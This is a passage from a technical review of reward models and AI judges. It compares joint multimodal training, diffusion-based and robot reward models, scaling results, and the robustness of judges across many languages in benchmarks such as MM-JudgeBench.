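| None | 29.6% | 48.2% | 53.2% | 50.2% |
| Answers about images | 47.4% | 61.5% | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| Answers about videos | 40.2% | 74.2% | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| Generated images | 41.0% | 55.8% | 64.0% | 55.2% |
| Generated videos | 36.0% | 62.7% | 60.2% | 62.4% |
| The tested task only, with more training steps | 49.0% | 75.5% | 65.0% | 63.1% |
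| All four | 66.1% | 84.0% | 70.9% | 79.3% |

Every kind of training improved every score, and joint training gave the best result on all four tests. But some of the transfer may be superficial. Before training, the backbone scored 29.6% when judging answers about images, far below chance, so almost any practice at comparing two responses and stating a verdict could have helped.

More data could also explain the joint model's lead. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the single-task judges for as many steps as the joint model, which improved them by only 0.7 to 1.6 points. But the extra steps repeated the same examples, and the joint model was trained on nearly five times as many different examples as the judge for answers about images, which had 50,000.

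Another experiment in the paper is better evidence against this objection. The team trained a judge on 10,000 examples of each of four tasks, and the total of 40,000 was still fewer than any single-task judge had. It scored 58.1% on answers about images, 10.7 points more than the judge trained on 50,000 examples of that task alone. On answers about videos, it trailed the single-task judge by only 1.2 points with about a fifth as many examples of that task. On generated images, it trailed by 1.9 points with about a seventh as many. Data from other tasks can evidently replace much of the task-specific data.

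In the same experiment, accuracy on generated videos fell from 71.5% to 69.8% when the team kept 10,000 examples of generated videos and increased each of the other tasks to 30,000. It rose to 72.9% when generated videos also had 30,000. The drop is small, and the paper does not report how much results vary between runs, but it is in the direction that supporters of specialised models predict.

Joint training also gave a modest benefit when the judges were used to train an image generator. Wang and colleagues used several judges to choose DPO training pairs for SDXL, an open model. SDXL's score on PickScore, a separate reward model for images, rose from 57.8 to 66.1 with a judge trained only on generated images and to 68.3 with the jointly trained UnifiedReward. The specialised judge therefore achieved about four-fifths of UnifiedReward's gain.

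### Nine tasks and two specialists

Jin and colleagues tested a scalar reward model on a wider range of tasks. The model is built on MiniCPM-o 2.6, which accepts text, images, video and sound. Their benchmark has 3,725 human-labelled pairs covering nine tasks, and each pair comes with a criterion, such as how closely an image follows its prompt. Two responses can tie, so random guessing would be right less than 50% of the time. The table shows results for six of the tasks and the average for all nine.

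| Training data | Text answers | Answers about images | Generated images | Generated videos | Edited images | Generated audio | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted as a judge) | 61.4% | 51.9% | 47.4% | 39.7% | 39.3% | 21.9% | 46.7% |
| Text | 74.3% | 54.7% | 45.4% | 43.9% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 57.1% |
| Answers about images | 74.5% | 59.6% | 41.5% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 61.3% | 58.8% |
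| Generated images and videos | 52.3% | 45.8% | 58.9% | 64.8% | 60.3% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| All | 75.3% | 60.2% | 58.4% | 64.1% | 59.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% |

The general model beat the best specialised one by 6.5 points on average. But on the tasks each specialised model was trained for, the general model never led by more than 1 point, and it was slightly behind on generated images and videos. Most of its lead came from tasks the specialised models weren't trained for.

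A fairer comparison is between the general model and a pair of specialised models that divide the tasks. If the model trained on answers about images handled the four tasks with text responses, and the model trained on generated images and videos handled the other five, their average would be 64.4%, based on a calculation from the published results. That is 1 point below the general model. With 3,725 pairs, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the two approaches are nearly indistinguishable here.

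The narrow models also suggest dividing the work by whether the response is text or visual, more than by whether the prompt includes an image. Models trained on answers about images judged plain text as well as models trained on text did, whereas in the BaseReward results image preferences were a poorer substitute for text preferences. Training on generated images and videos lowered accuracy on text answers by 9 points compared with the untrained backbone.

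Variety in the criteria mattered about as much as variety in the tasks. The full training set has 317,000 pairs, and 69,000 of them include a particular preference for the model to follow. Removing those pairs from training lowered the average by 6.7 points. Since every test pair also includes a criterion, some of the drop may have occurred because the model was less familiar with the format.

Existing specialised models still scored highest on some tasks. With ties excluded, the CLIP-based HPSv2 scored 73.7% on generated images, compared with 67.1% for the general model. HPSv2 scored 49.2% on text, which is about chance. UnifiedReward scored highest on generated videos (79.8%) but only 46.9% on edited images, a task missing from its training data.

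### Reward models built from image generators

A more extreme specialisation is to build the reward model from an image generator. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. They usually work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and decode it into pixels at the end. A reward model built on a vision-language model needs the decoded picture. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiNa-LRM, a reward model that scores the latent directly, without decoding it. DiNa-LRM is built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator with about 2 billion parameters.

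A diffusion model learns from noisy images, so the team also adds noise to both images in each preference pair. More noise hides more of the content, and the training objective allows for this by treating the preference as less certain:

P(A beats B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(2s²)), with s² = 2t² + 0.01.

Here t is the noise level, from 0 to 1, and Φ converts a distance on the bell curve to a probability. If A leads by 0.5, the probability that A is better is above 99.9% with no noise, 73% at t = 0.4 and 62% at t = 0.8.

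Liu and colleagues trained on about 800,000 pairs from the HPDv3 dataset and tested on held-out HPDv3 pairs and three other datasets. HPSv3, a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model, comes from the same project as HPDv3. MPS is an older model based on CLIP.

| Reward model | Backbone | HPDv3 | Average of the three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Vision-language | 76.0% | 74.4% |
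| UnifiedReward | Vision-language | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| MPS | CLIP | 64.3% | 72.6% |
| DiNa-LRM, one noise level | Diffusion | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | Diffusion | 74.9% | 71.7% |

With three noise levels, DiNa-LRM comes within 2.4 points of HPSv3 on the published average across all four datasets. That average includes HPDv3, the source of DiNa-LRM's training data, where it beat MPS by more than 10 points. On the other datasets, it did slightly worse than MPS. These results fit the view that a broader backbone generalises better to new data, but HPSv3 is also several times larger than DiNa-LRM.

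DiNa-LRM did benefit from another kind of breadth, training on varied noise levels. When Liu and colleagues trained it only on clean images, it scored 74.4% on HPDv3, the training source, and 59.2% on HPDv2, an older dataset. When they drew noise levels evenly from the whole range, those scores rose to 75.1% and 78.7%. Adjusting the certainty for noise raised the HPDv2 score further, to 82.1%. The backbone and preference pairs were the same each time, so training on varied noise levels greatly improved transfer to HPDv2 while barely affecting the HPDv3 score.

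The main advantage of a diffusion-based reward model is that it needs less memory and computation. In a training method that passes the reward's gradient back into the image generator, DiNa-LRM used 51% less peak memory than HPSv3 and 71% less computation for the reward. Over 150 training steps, it also raised the generator's PickScore faster than HPSv3 did, even though PickScore was not part of the training.

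However, DiNa-LRM is closely tied to one family of generators because it reads a particular generator's latents, and Liu and colleagues say that transfer to others is not guaranteed. It can also miss flaws that appear only in the pixels, and long training against it sometimes added unrelated objects to images or changed their style. A vision-language reward model is slower but can score pictures from any source.

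### Rewards for robots

Robots are a harder test of general reward models because the camera, the scene, the task and the robot all change. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vision-language model can grade a robot's progress from 1 to 5, given a video and the robot's instruction. The benchmark has 2,831 videos of 14 types of real robots, with human-checked scores. None of the general models tested did well across all the tasks.

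They then trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, for this job on about 45,000 scored videos. The two ranked first and fourth of the 22 models tested, ahead of much larger ones. In reinforcement learning on a real robot, the 8-billion-parameter model led to more successful behaviour than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. Its results were also closer to those obtained with rewards from people.

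Most collections of robot videos show only successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures for training in two ways. They paired videos with different instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a cup in the sink became a failed attempt to put it on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short, so that the task was only partly finished. Both methods teach the reward model sensitivity to the instruction and the video, because changing either one changes the correct score.

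These methods could also create shortcuts, because a rewritten instruction may sound different from an original one and a shortened video may be recognisable from its length. The test set includes examples made in the same ways, so the specially trained models may have an advantage there that would not carry over to natural failures. The real-robot results are better evidence because the failures in those trials occurred naturally.

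Lee and colleagues also used simulation to choose what kind of reward the models should give. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-VL model to predict whether the robot succeeded, its progress on a continuous scale, or its progress in five steps. On three manipulation tasks, robots trained on either progress score learned almost as fast as those trained on the simulator's true reward, while robots trained on predicted success learned much more slowly. The accuracy of the reward models also correlated with the performance of the robots trained on them, at 0.83. This is more encouraging than the mixed results for language models, but the reward models compared were mostly different stages of the same training.

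RoboReward is more specialised than a general vision-language model because it was trained only on robot videos, but it covers 14 types of robot. The results support training a reward model on the kind of input it will score. They don't show that one model for all 14 types is better than a separate model for each, because the team did not train separate models.

### Dividing the work

Broad training helped most when a task had little preference data of its own. Jin and colleagues had no audio in their training data, but their model trained on all the other inputs scored 64.0% on generated audio, higher than any model trained on a narrower mixture. When a task already had plenty of data, broad training added at most one point in their experiments but 7 to 19 points in Wang and colleagues'. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two studies used different backbones, data and types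 of reward model. Broader data of the wrong kind did not improve coding in BaseReward or image editing in UnifiedReward.

A developer can also combine a general reward model with a simpler, specialised reward. Zhang and colleagues used three kinds of reward to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model with GRPO. The first was a rule that gave a point for matching the known answer, the second was BaseReward's score, and the third applied the rule first and used BaseReward only when the answers did not match.

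| Reward | MathVista (mathematics) | WildVision (conversation) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.8% | 48.4% |
| Rule | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| BaseReward | 60.9% | 54.0% |
| Rule, then BaseReward | 64.3% | 54.0% |

The rule improved results in mathematics but worsened them in conversation, while BaseReward did the opposite. Combining them did at least as well as either alone on both tests. The differences are small and come from single runs, but the pattern makes sense because an exact match is a reliable sign of quality in mathematics but not in conversation.

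Using several reward models in one batch raises the same problem as mixing languages, because each model's scores have their own level. The scores also differ in spread. GRPO removes the difference in level by comparing responses to the same prompt, and the usual version also removes the difference in spread by dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation.

When one reward model handles text and another handles images, software can easily choose between them by checking whether the prompt includes an image. Choosing by language is harder, because identification tools can mislabel prompts that mix languages. Languages with little text would also have the least data for training a specialised model, so they have the most to gain from a shared one. None of these experiments compares one multilingual reward model with a separate model for each language.

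## Whether larger models are more robust

Model size could explain some gains that look like benefits of breadth, such as HPSv3's lead on new data over the much smaller DiNa-LRM.

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters in the backbone, the amount of data used to pretrain it, or the number of preference pairs used to train the reward model. The three often increase together. Comparing models from one family is the best available way to test the effect of parameter count, because developers usually pretrain a family in much the same way. The effect of the amount of pretraining data is harder to test because each amount requires a new backbone, and the evidence is mostly indirect.

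### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) varied both model size and preference data. They built about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, treating the reply with more net votes as the better response. They trained text-only reward models on Qwen2.5 backbones with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets.

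On the three adversarial test sets, the loss fell steadily with more preference data at every model size. In these sets, the worse response contained a planted error or read well but missed the point. Six sets had objectively correct answers, in areas such as mathematics, code and science. The smallest model did not improve on any of them, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all six. On the three subjective sets, which record what people or GPT-4 preferred, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every size.

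The team describes the objective results as emergent, meaning that the ability appears only in larger models. But with three widely spaced sizes, we can't tell whether it appears suddenly or grows gradually between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The loss can also rise without the rankings getting worse. For example, a model that ranks 60% of pairs correctly and separates every pair by one point has an average loss of 0.71. If training widens every gap to three points without changing the order, the loss rises to 1.25.

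Style was part of the problem on the subjective sets. Some annotators prefer long, heavily formatted answers, and larger reward models gave less weight to these features. After adjustment for four style features, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on the labels from GPT-4. More preference data still did not help.

The same shift away from style is evidence that scale can weaken a model's reliance on a shortcut. On held-out forum pairs where the better reply was longer, accuracy was 82% early in training and stayed roughly there. Where the better reply was shorter, accuracy started at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model learned to prefer longer replies first, then slowly learned the exceptions. It can only learn exceptions that are in the data, so more pairs from a source where the better response is always longer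 would not have the same effect.

The source of the pairs affected accuracy even when their number was fixed. Before the main experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.4% with Stack Exchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora.

### How parameters and preference data interact

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the forum training. Their results let us compare the benefit of more parameters with that of more preferences. The averages below are calculated from the published scores on five objective and three adversarial tests.

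| Tests | Fine-tuning pairs | 7B | 7B, forum training first | 72B | 72B, forum training first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 7,000 | 64.4% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 70.8% |
| Objective | 100,000 | 64.2% | 65.4% | 68.0% | 71.6% |
| Objective | 800,000 | 68.3% | 69.4% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Adversarial | 7,000 | 79.5% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| Adversarial | 100,000 | 79.8% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
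| Adversarial | 800,000 | 82.4% | 83.6% | 85.9% | 85.5% |

On the objective tests, a tenfold increase in parameters added only 1.1 points when the models were trained on 7,000 pairs, but 5.2 points when they were trained on 800,000. The small model trained on 800,000 pairs also beat the large one trained on 7,000. Forum training added 5.3 points to the large model in the first row and 0.8 to the small one. A large backbone therefore seems to need a lot of preference data before its size helps much on these tests. But the three fine-tuning datasets also differ in content, so the number of pairs may not be the only cause.

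On the adversarial tests, by contrast, the large model scored about 4 points higher than the small one with every dataset, and the forum training helped most when there were few other pairs. With 7,000 pairs, the small model with forum training outscored the large model without it, so more preference data can make up for a smaller backbone when the task is to spot a flawed answer.

These experiments used only text and did not compare languages. They support the size explanation in general, but they don't show that a larger model loses less accuracy when the language changes or that it makes better use of the details in a photograph.

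### Pretraining the reward model itself

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, scaled up another kind of reward training, which needs no preferences. In their method, POLAR, many language models answer the same prompts, and the reward model learns to tell whether two answers came from the same one. If A₁ and A₂ are answers from one language model and B₁ is an answer from another, the loss is

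loss = −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁)).

No one has to label the answers by hand, because the team knows which model wrote each one. A second stage uses human rankings to teach the reward model which differences matter. The finished model scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, which the developer must supply.

To measure the effect of scale, Dou and colleagues trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. The loss on held-out data closely followed

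loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425),

where N is the number of parameters. As a function of the computation used in training, C, the best loss followed 2.4 × C^(−0.0342). These exponents are small. Ten times as many parameters lower the loss by about 9%, and ten times as much computation lowers it by about 8%. The loss measures how well the model recognises which answers share an author, so the formula doesn't directly predict accuracy on human preferences.

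The two full-size versions, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, predicted human preferences about equally well, but the larger one was more useful in training. Training Llama 3.1 8B with the smaller reward model raised its average over 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 52.7%, while training it with the larger one raised the average to 56.3%. For the three other language models tested, the larger reward model's advantage was smaller, between 0.6 and 1.9 points.

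Dou and colleagues also removed parts of the method. The table shows the average score of InternLM3 8B after training with each reward model. Before training, it scored 56.5%.

| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | 57.6% | 59.7% | 2.1 |
| With a reference answer | 59.5% | 60.8% | 1.3 |
| With a reference answer and POLAR pretraining | 62.6% | 63.2% | 0.6 |

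The smaller model trained with the full method beat the larger one with ordinary training by 2.9 points. Better training reduced the benefit of size here but increased it on the WorldPM team's objective tests, so extra training does not always help large reward models more than small ones.

The team also reports that the 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model guided training better than a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model. But POLAR had access to a reference answer during reinforcement learning and WorldPM did not, so this is a poor test of the effect of size.

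### Twenty-five languages with images

The most direct evidence on size, language and images together comes from MM-JudgeBench, which *Lost in Translation* presented in April 2026. It tests 22 vision-language models as judges in 25 languages. The team classes only one of these languages, Kazakh, as low-resource.

The team used Gemini 3 Pro to translate questions and answers from English and left the images unchanged. One part of the benchmark, M-VL-RewardBench, has about 31,000 items translated from VL-RewardBench. The other, M-OpenCQA, has about 30,000 items on charts. Its labels come from GPT-5, so its scores measure agreement with GPT-5. At least two of three human annotators agreed with GPT-5's choice on 93.5% of a sample of 300 items.

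The team scored the translations with two automatic measures. A reviewer inspected those that scored below 0.75, and the team retranslated the bad ones and removed any that still scored too low. An annotator also checked about 200 items translated back into English and rated 0.5% as bad. Translating back can hide awkward wording, but a native Bengali speaker found no bad translations among 300.

Translation quality had a large effect on the scores. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 68.8% with translations from Gemini 3 Pro, 64.4% with those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 58.1% with those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the variance across languages rose from 1.6 to 13.2 with the weakest translator. The ranking of the judges stayed the same throughout, which the team takes as evidence that its findings reflect the judges rather than the translations.

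The unchanged order supports comparisons between judges more than comparisons between languages. The first two translators scored 0.91 and 0.88 on one of the automatic measures, yet switching between them lowered the largest Qwen judge's score by 4.4 points. If Kazakh translations were worse than Spanish ones by a similar amount, that could explain several points of a judge's lower score in Kazakh.

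GPT-5 had the highest average on M-VL-RewardBench, 81.3%, and scored between 80.6% and 82.5% in every language. GPT-5 Mini averaged 78.1% and GPT-5 Nano 73.2%. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of parameter count. The open models provide better evidence because their sizes are known.

### Scores below chance

Many judges averaged less than 50% on M-VL-RewardBench. One reason is that the team counted an answer as wrong if its software couldn't extract a verdict from it. LLaVA-Critic, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge, averaged 49.5%, which the team calls a sign of poor generalisation. But the model followed the required output format only 69.3% of the time. If all the remaining responses were counted as wrong, its accuracy on the readable ones was 49.5 / 69.3, or about 71%, which is close to the largest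 Qwen judge's score.

The estimate is rough because the software may have extracted verdicts from some badly formatted responses, and the readable responses may have involved easier pairs. Still, LLaVA-Critic's low score could come mostly from its formatting. Bad formatting and poor judgment would both be problems for a developer who reads its verdicts automatically, but formatting is much easier to fix.

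Formatting errors can't explain all the low scores, because Gemma 3 12B followed the format 99.8% of the time and still averaged 42.0%. A bias towards the first answer can't explain them all either, because the team showed every pair in both orders, and a judge that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. Gemma must have systematically chosen the worse answer in many pairs. Like the judges that Zou and colleagues tested, it may have tended to choose informative answers that contradicted the image.

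### Size within and between model families

Within a model family, larger models nearly always had higher average accuracy. The team tested three open families at several sizes on M-VL-RewardBench, M-OpenCQA and M-MM-RewardBench, a translation of Multimodal RewardBench with more than 100,000 items. Average accuracy rose in 25 of the 27 steps from one size to the next, excluding one Qwen model that uses only part of its network at a time. The team concludes that size is a poor predictor of multilingual robustness, but for average accuracy this is true only between families. For example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 61.9% on M-VL-RewardBench, while Gemma 3 27B scored 45.0%.

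The ranking of model families also depends on the test. On M-MM-RewardBench, Gemma 3 27B scored 61.9%, compared with 57.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

Total parameters can be a misleading measure of size. The Qwen model left out of that count, a mixture of experts, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It averaged 63.4% on M-VL-RewardBench, close to the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model (62.2%) and well below the 32-billion-parameter one (68.8%).

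The benefit of size also varied by task. Increasing Qwen3-VL from 4 to 32 billion parameters raised its score by 8.8 points on hallucination and 5.5 on mathematics, but by only 1.0 on general instructions, where the largest version scored just 49.7%. This resembles the WorldPM result, in which larger models did better on questions with a definite answer but hardly any better on matters of taste.

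Larger judges were usually less affected by the order of the answers. On M-VL-RewardBench, accuracy differed between the two orders by 55.9 points for the 2-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 and by 5.4 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. For Qwen3-VL, the difference was 18.1 points at 2 billion parameters, 36.4 at 4 billion, 2.5 at 8 billion and 5.6 at 32 billion. In all three model families, the average difference was larger outside English, so a judge that seems free of this bias in English may still show it in other languages.

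### When a change in variance means something

Average accuracy can rise with model size even if some languages fall behind, so the team's claim about robustness depends partly on variance across languages. That variance did not decrease consistently with size. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL on the two sets whose labels do not come from GPT-5.

| Parameters | M-VL average | M-VL variance | M-VL English | M-VL Kazakh | M-MM average | M-MM variance | M-MM English | M-MM Kazakh |
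|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 54.3% | 1.6 | 55.5% | 50.5% | 51.4% | 3.9 | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| 4B | 61.9% | 2.5 | 62.5% | 57.3% | 57.4% | 9.3 | 61.2% | 48.5% |
| 8B | 62.2% | 1.8 | 62.9% | 58.5% | 60.9% | 6.3 | 63.2% | 52.1% |
| 32B | 68.8% | 3.3 | 69.6% | 62.0% | 65.4% | 0.9 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

On M-VL-RewardBench, the largest model has the highest variance across languages, so it is the least robust by that measure, but its accuracy in its worst language, Kazakh, is 6.3 points above the smallest model's accuracy in its best. Kazakh accounts for about 60% of the largest model's variance. Without Kazakh, the variance is 1.0 for the smallest model and 1.3 for the largest. Kazakh accuracy rose by 11.5 points from the smallest model to the largest, which was less than the average gain in the other languages.

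Differences this small may also be noise. With 31,000 items in 25 languages, each language has about 1,240. If a judge's true accuracy is p and a language has n items, chance in the selection of items gives the measured accuracy a variance of

p(1 − p) / n.

For p = 0.6 and n = 1,240, the sampling variance p(1 − p)/n is 0.00019, or about 1.9 squared percentage points. If each language had an independent set of items, a judge equally accurate in all 25 languages would show a variance near 2 by chance. Most of the reported variances for M-VL-RewardBench are about that size or smaller.

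The items are not independent, however, because every language has translations of the same ones. An item that is hard in Czech is probably hard in Polish too, so a difficult selection lowers both scores together and has less effect on the difference between them. If ρ is the correlation between a judge's successes on the same item in two languages, the noise falls to

(1 − ρ) × p(1 − p) / n.

GPT-5's variance of 0.2 is well below the 1.2 expected from independent samples at its accuracy, so its ρ must be high. Weaker judges, whose verdicts are more erratic, may have a lower ρ. Without knowing ρ for each judge, readers can't tell whether the difference between variances of 1.8 and 0.9 is real.

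A paired test would solve this by comparing verdicts on the same item. Suppose a judge gets 100 items right only in English, 60 right only in Turkish, and the other 1,080 either right in both languages or wrong in both. Its accuracy is 3.2 points higher in English. Treating the languages as independent samples gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The paired test uses only the 160 items where the languages differ and gives a standard error of about 1 point, so the gap is much harder to attribute to chance. The team has the verdicts needed for such tests but reports only averages and variances.

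M-MM-RewardBench gives a clearer picture because it has at least 4,000 items per language, which lowers the noise to about 0.6, assuming independence. On this benchmark, variance rises from 3.9 to 9.3 and then drops to 0.9 at 32 billion parameters. It probably rises because the smallest model is close to chance in every language and has little accuracy to lose, while the middle models have learned to judge in English but not in Kazakh. Between 8 and 32 billion parameters, English accuracy rises by only 2.7 points, while Kazakh rises by 9.1 and Bengali by 8.4. Gemma 3 follows the same pattern, with variances of 2.3, 3.6 and 0.9 at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

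The 6.4-point decrease in the gap between English and Kazakh on M-MM-RewardBench is the best evidence that size can make a judge more robust to a change of language, and it counts against the team's conclusion. It isn't decisive, because the gap on M-VL-RewardBench grows from 4.4 points at 8 billion parameters to 7.6 at 32 billion. But that 3.2-point increase is only slightly more than one standard error if the samples are independent, while the decrease on M-MM-RewardBench is about four standard errors.

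### Training in place of size

Fine-tuning can help a smaller judge match a larger one. The team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on M-MM-RewardBench and tested it on M-VL-RewardBench. They report a gain of 10% over the same model prompted to explain its verdicts, and 14% over the model prompted for a verdict alone. If the 10% is in percentage points, the fine-tuned judge scored about 72%, more than the 32-billion-parameter judge that was not fine-tuned. If it is relative, the fine-tuned judge scored about 68%, roughly the same as the larger one. The team did not fine-tune a version on English alone, so it is unclear whether the gain required training data in 25 languages.

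Fine-tuning may make up for a judge's smaller size only when the test data resemble the training data. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) compared Llama-based text judges that graded answers from 1 to 5 in English, Spanish and Basque. Fine-tuned judges with 8 billion parameters were competitive with 70-billion-parameter and proprietary models on test data produced the same way as the training data. On differently produced data with human grades, large judges without fine-tuning did better. Fine-tuning still helped small judges on this data, but it could make large ones worse.

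Even at a fixed size, the languages in which a model judges well can depend heavily on the text it was trained on. The same study tested Latxa, a version of Llama with further training on Basque. Before any training as a judge, the 8-billion-parameter Latxa's grades had a correlation with the reference grades of 0.75 in Basque, 0.53 in English and 0.27 in Spanish. Fine-tuning it as a judge raised all three above 0.8, so judge training can remove much of the difference.

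Studies have reached different conclusions about whether larger models are more consistent across languages. Fu and Liu found that larger judges were not more consistent, though they tested only correct answers. *Found in Translation* (2025) compared two sizes of model in each of several families. The larger model usually gave more consistent answers, with Gemini 2.0 as a slight exception. These were ordinary language models answering questions, so the result may not hold when such models act as judges.

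Another study of language models, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), separates robustness from accuracy more cleanly. Researchers split words into unusual tokens and tested how well the models coped. On multilingual mathematics, Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters were about equally accurate on normal text, at 44% to 45%, but the loss from unusual tokens fell from 21.1% for the smallest to 16.2% for the largest. On multiple-choice questions, the smallest model often failed to follow instructions, so its robustness scores were unreliable. MM-JudgeBench has a similar problem. Its smallest judges produced the required format less than 90% of the time, so some of the improvement from 2 to 4 billion parameters may come from better formatting.

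### Whether using the image matters more than size

*MJ1* (2026) makes the strongest case against relying on model size for judgments about images, arguing that judges have enough capacity but use the image poorly. As a judge writes a long explanation, its attention to the image declines, so the final score may depend mostly on text. The paper cites earlier work in which a vision-language model could drop half its image tokens after the second layer with almost no loss in performance.

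The MJ1 judge first describes the images, then lists the claims in each response, checks each claim against its descriptions, and finally evaluates and scores the responses. Its base model is a Qwen3-VL mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters. In the first stage of training, it learned to imitate written examples of this reasoning. The second stage used reinforcement learning, and one of the rewards was for choosing the same response after the two swapped places.

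MJ1 scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, while its backbone, which is the same size, scored 58.5%. Qwen3-VL scored 64.6% with 32 billion parameters and 62.9% with 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.3%. MJ1's 18.5-point gain over its backbone is strong evidence that training matters more here than the differences in size among open models.

This result is weaker evidence that the gain came from looking at the images, because the team never trained a version on the same data without the fixed order. They did test the order on the untrained backbone, where it raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. With 500 items per task, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the visual reasoning gain may be noise. Both gains are small compared with the total, and much of the rest could come from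 ordinary preference learning, since the 70,000 training examples covered three of the benchmark's four categories.

The reward for reversing a preference doesn't guarantee that the judge uses the image. It penalises a judge that favours the first position, but a judge that always preferred the more detailed answer would earn it without looking at the image. The team acknowledges that a model could in principle earn this reward with consistent reasoning that ignores the image.

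The team also gave the untrained backbone the wrong images or a blank one. Accuracy fell close to chance in both cases, and the verdicts were least consistent when the images were wrong. So the backbone was already relying on the images, at least on these tasks. This is unsurprising in image editing, where the responses are images. A judge may therefore be able to rely heavily on images and still judge them badly.

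Among the untrained judges, larger models still scored higher on this benchmark. Qwen3-VL rose from 59.3% at 8 billion parameters to 64.6% at 32 billion, and Gemma 3 from 50.7% at 4 billion to 57.3% at 27 billion. Larger models may do better partly because they use images better, in which case the two explanations overlap.

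## Experiments that could separate the explanations

The effect of a judge's size is hard to measure because judges of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. The effect of breadth is even harder to measure, for the same reason. The table lists what tends to change at once when a developer replaces a narrow reward model with a broad one.

| Difference | Typical narrow model | Typical broad model |
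|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Fewer | More |
| Amount of pretraining text | Less | More |
| Languages in pretraining | Mostly English | Dozens |
| Images in pretraining | None | Many, paired with text |
| Instruction tuning | Little | Several stages |
| Preference data | One source, in English | Many sources, sometimes many languages |
| Training objective | Bradley-Terry loss | Often written verdicts and reinforcement learning |
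| Exposure to the benchmark | Less likely, because the backbone is older | More likely |

Testing every combination of these eight differences, with two settings for each, would require 2⁸ = 256 reward models. Researchers instead vary one or two differences and hold the others as constant as they can.

### One preference dataset, many backbones

Researchers can measure what the backbone contributes by training different backbones on identical preferences, as Christian and colleagues did to compare values. Ahrabian and colleagues used this design to compare accuracy. They trained 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, on one English preference dataset and compared each with a Llama 3 model in the same size group. They reported that the best backbone outperformed Llama by up to 14% in relative terms.

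The team tuned the learning rate separately for each backbone, whereas Christian and colleagues used the same settings for all of theirs. A shared learning rate may suit one backbone better than another, but separate tuning means the training recipes differ.

Using the same preference data doesn't separate the effects of differences between the starting models, including instruction tuning, which can have a large effect on its own. Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models on several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The plain pretrained version scored 72.9% on RewardBench, and a version fine-tuned on example answers scored 84.2%. On safety questions, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 84.9%. Both versions had the same pretraining, so a study that compared an instruction-tuned multilingual model with a plain English one could easily mistake a gain from instruction tuning for a gain from training on more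 languages.

More instruction tuning does not always produce a better reward model. Training the same model further on preferences and automatically checkable answers lowered the reward model's score by 3% to 5%, but in *RewardBench 2* the best Llama starting point was Meta's own fully tuned version. A cleaner test of pretraining would start from plain pretrained models, give each the same instruction tuning, and then train them on preferences.

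### One backbone, many preference datasets

The reverse design keeps the backbone fixed and changes the preference data, as Li, Wen and colleagues did with three image datasets. It shows that data can change robustness, but not which property of the data mattered, because ready-made datasets differ in size, subject, answer length and labelling method.

Editing a single dataset gives a clearer answer. To test whether multilingual preferences help, a team could replace half of its English pairs with translations. This would keep the content and number of judgments the same, unlike in the mR3 experiments, where the multilingual set was also much larger. To test whether a model relies on a shortcut, the team could rewrite the worse answers so that their wording no longer identifies them as worse.

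A result from one backbone may not hold for another. Swahili preference data could help a backbone pretrained on little Swahili but add nothing to one that already judges Swahili responses well.

### A language model and its vision-trained version

Developers often build a vision-language model by training an existing language model further on images and text. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, starts from Qwen2.5. If a team trains a reward model from each version on the same text preferences, any difference between the reward models must come from changes made after the two versions separated. *BaseReward* includes one such comparison, on text.

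That later training adds captions, documents and new instruction data as well as images, so the extra text alone could make a vision-language model a better judge. A control would train the language model on the same text without the images.

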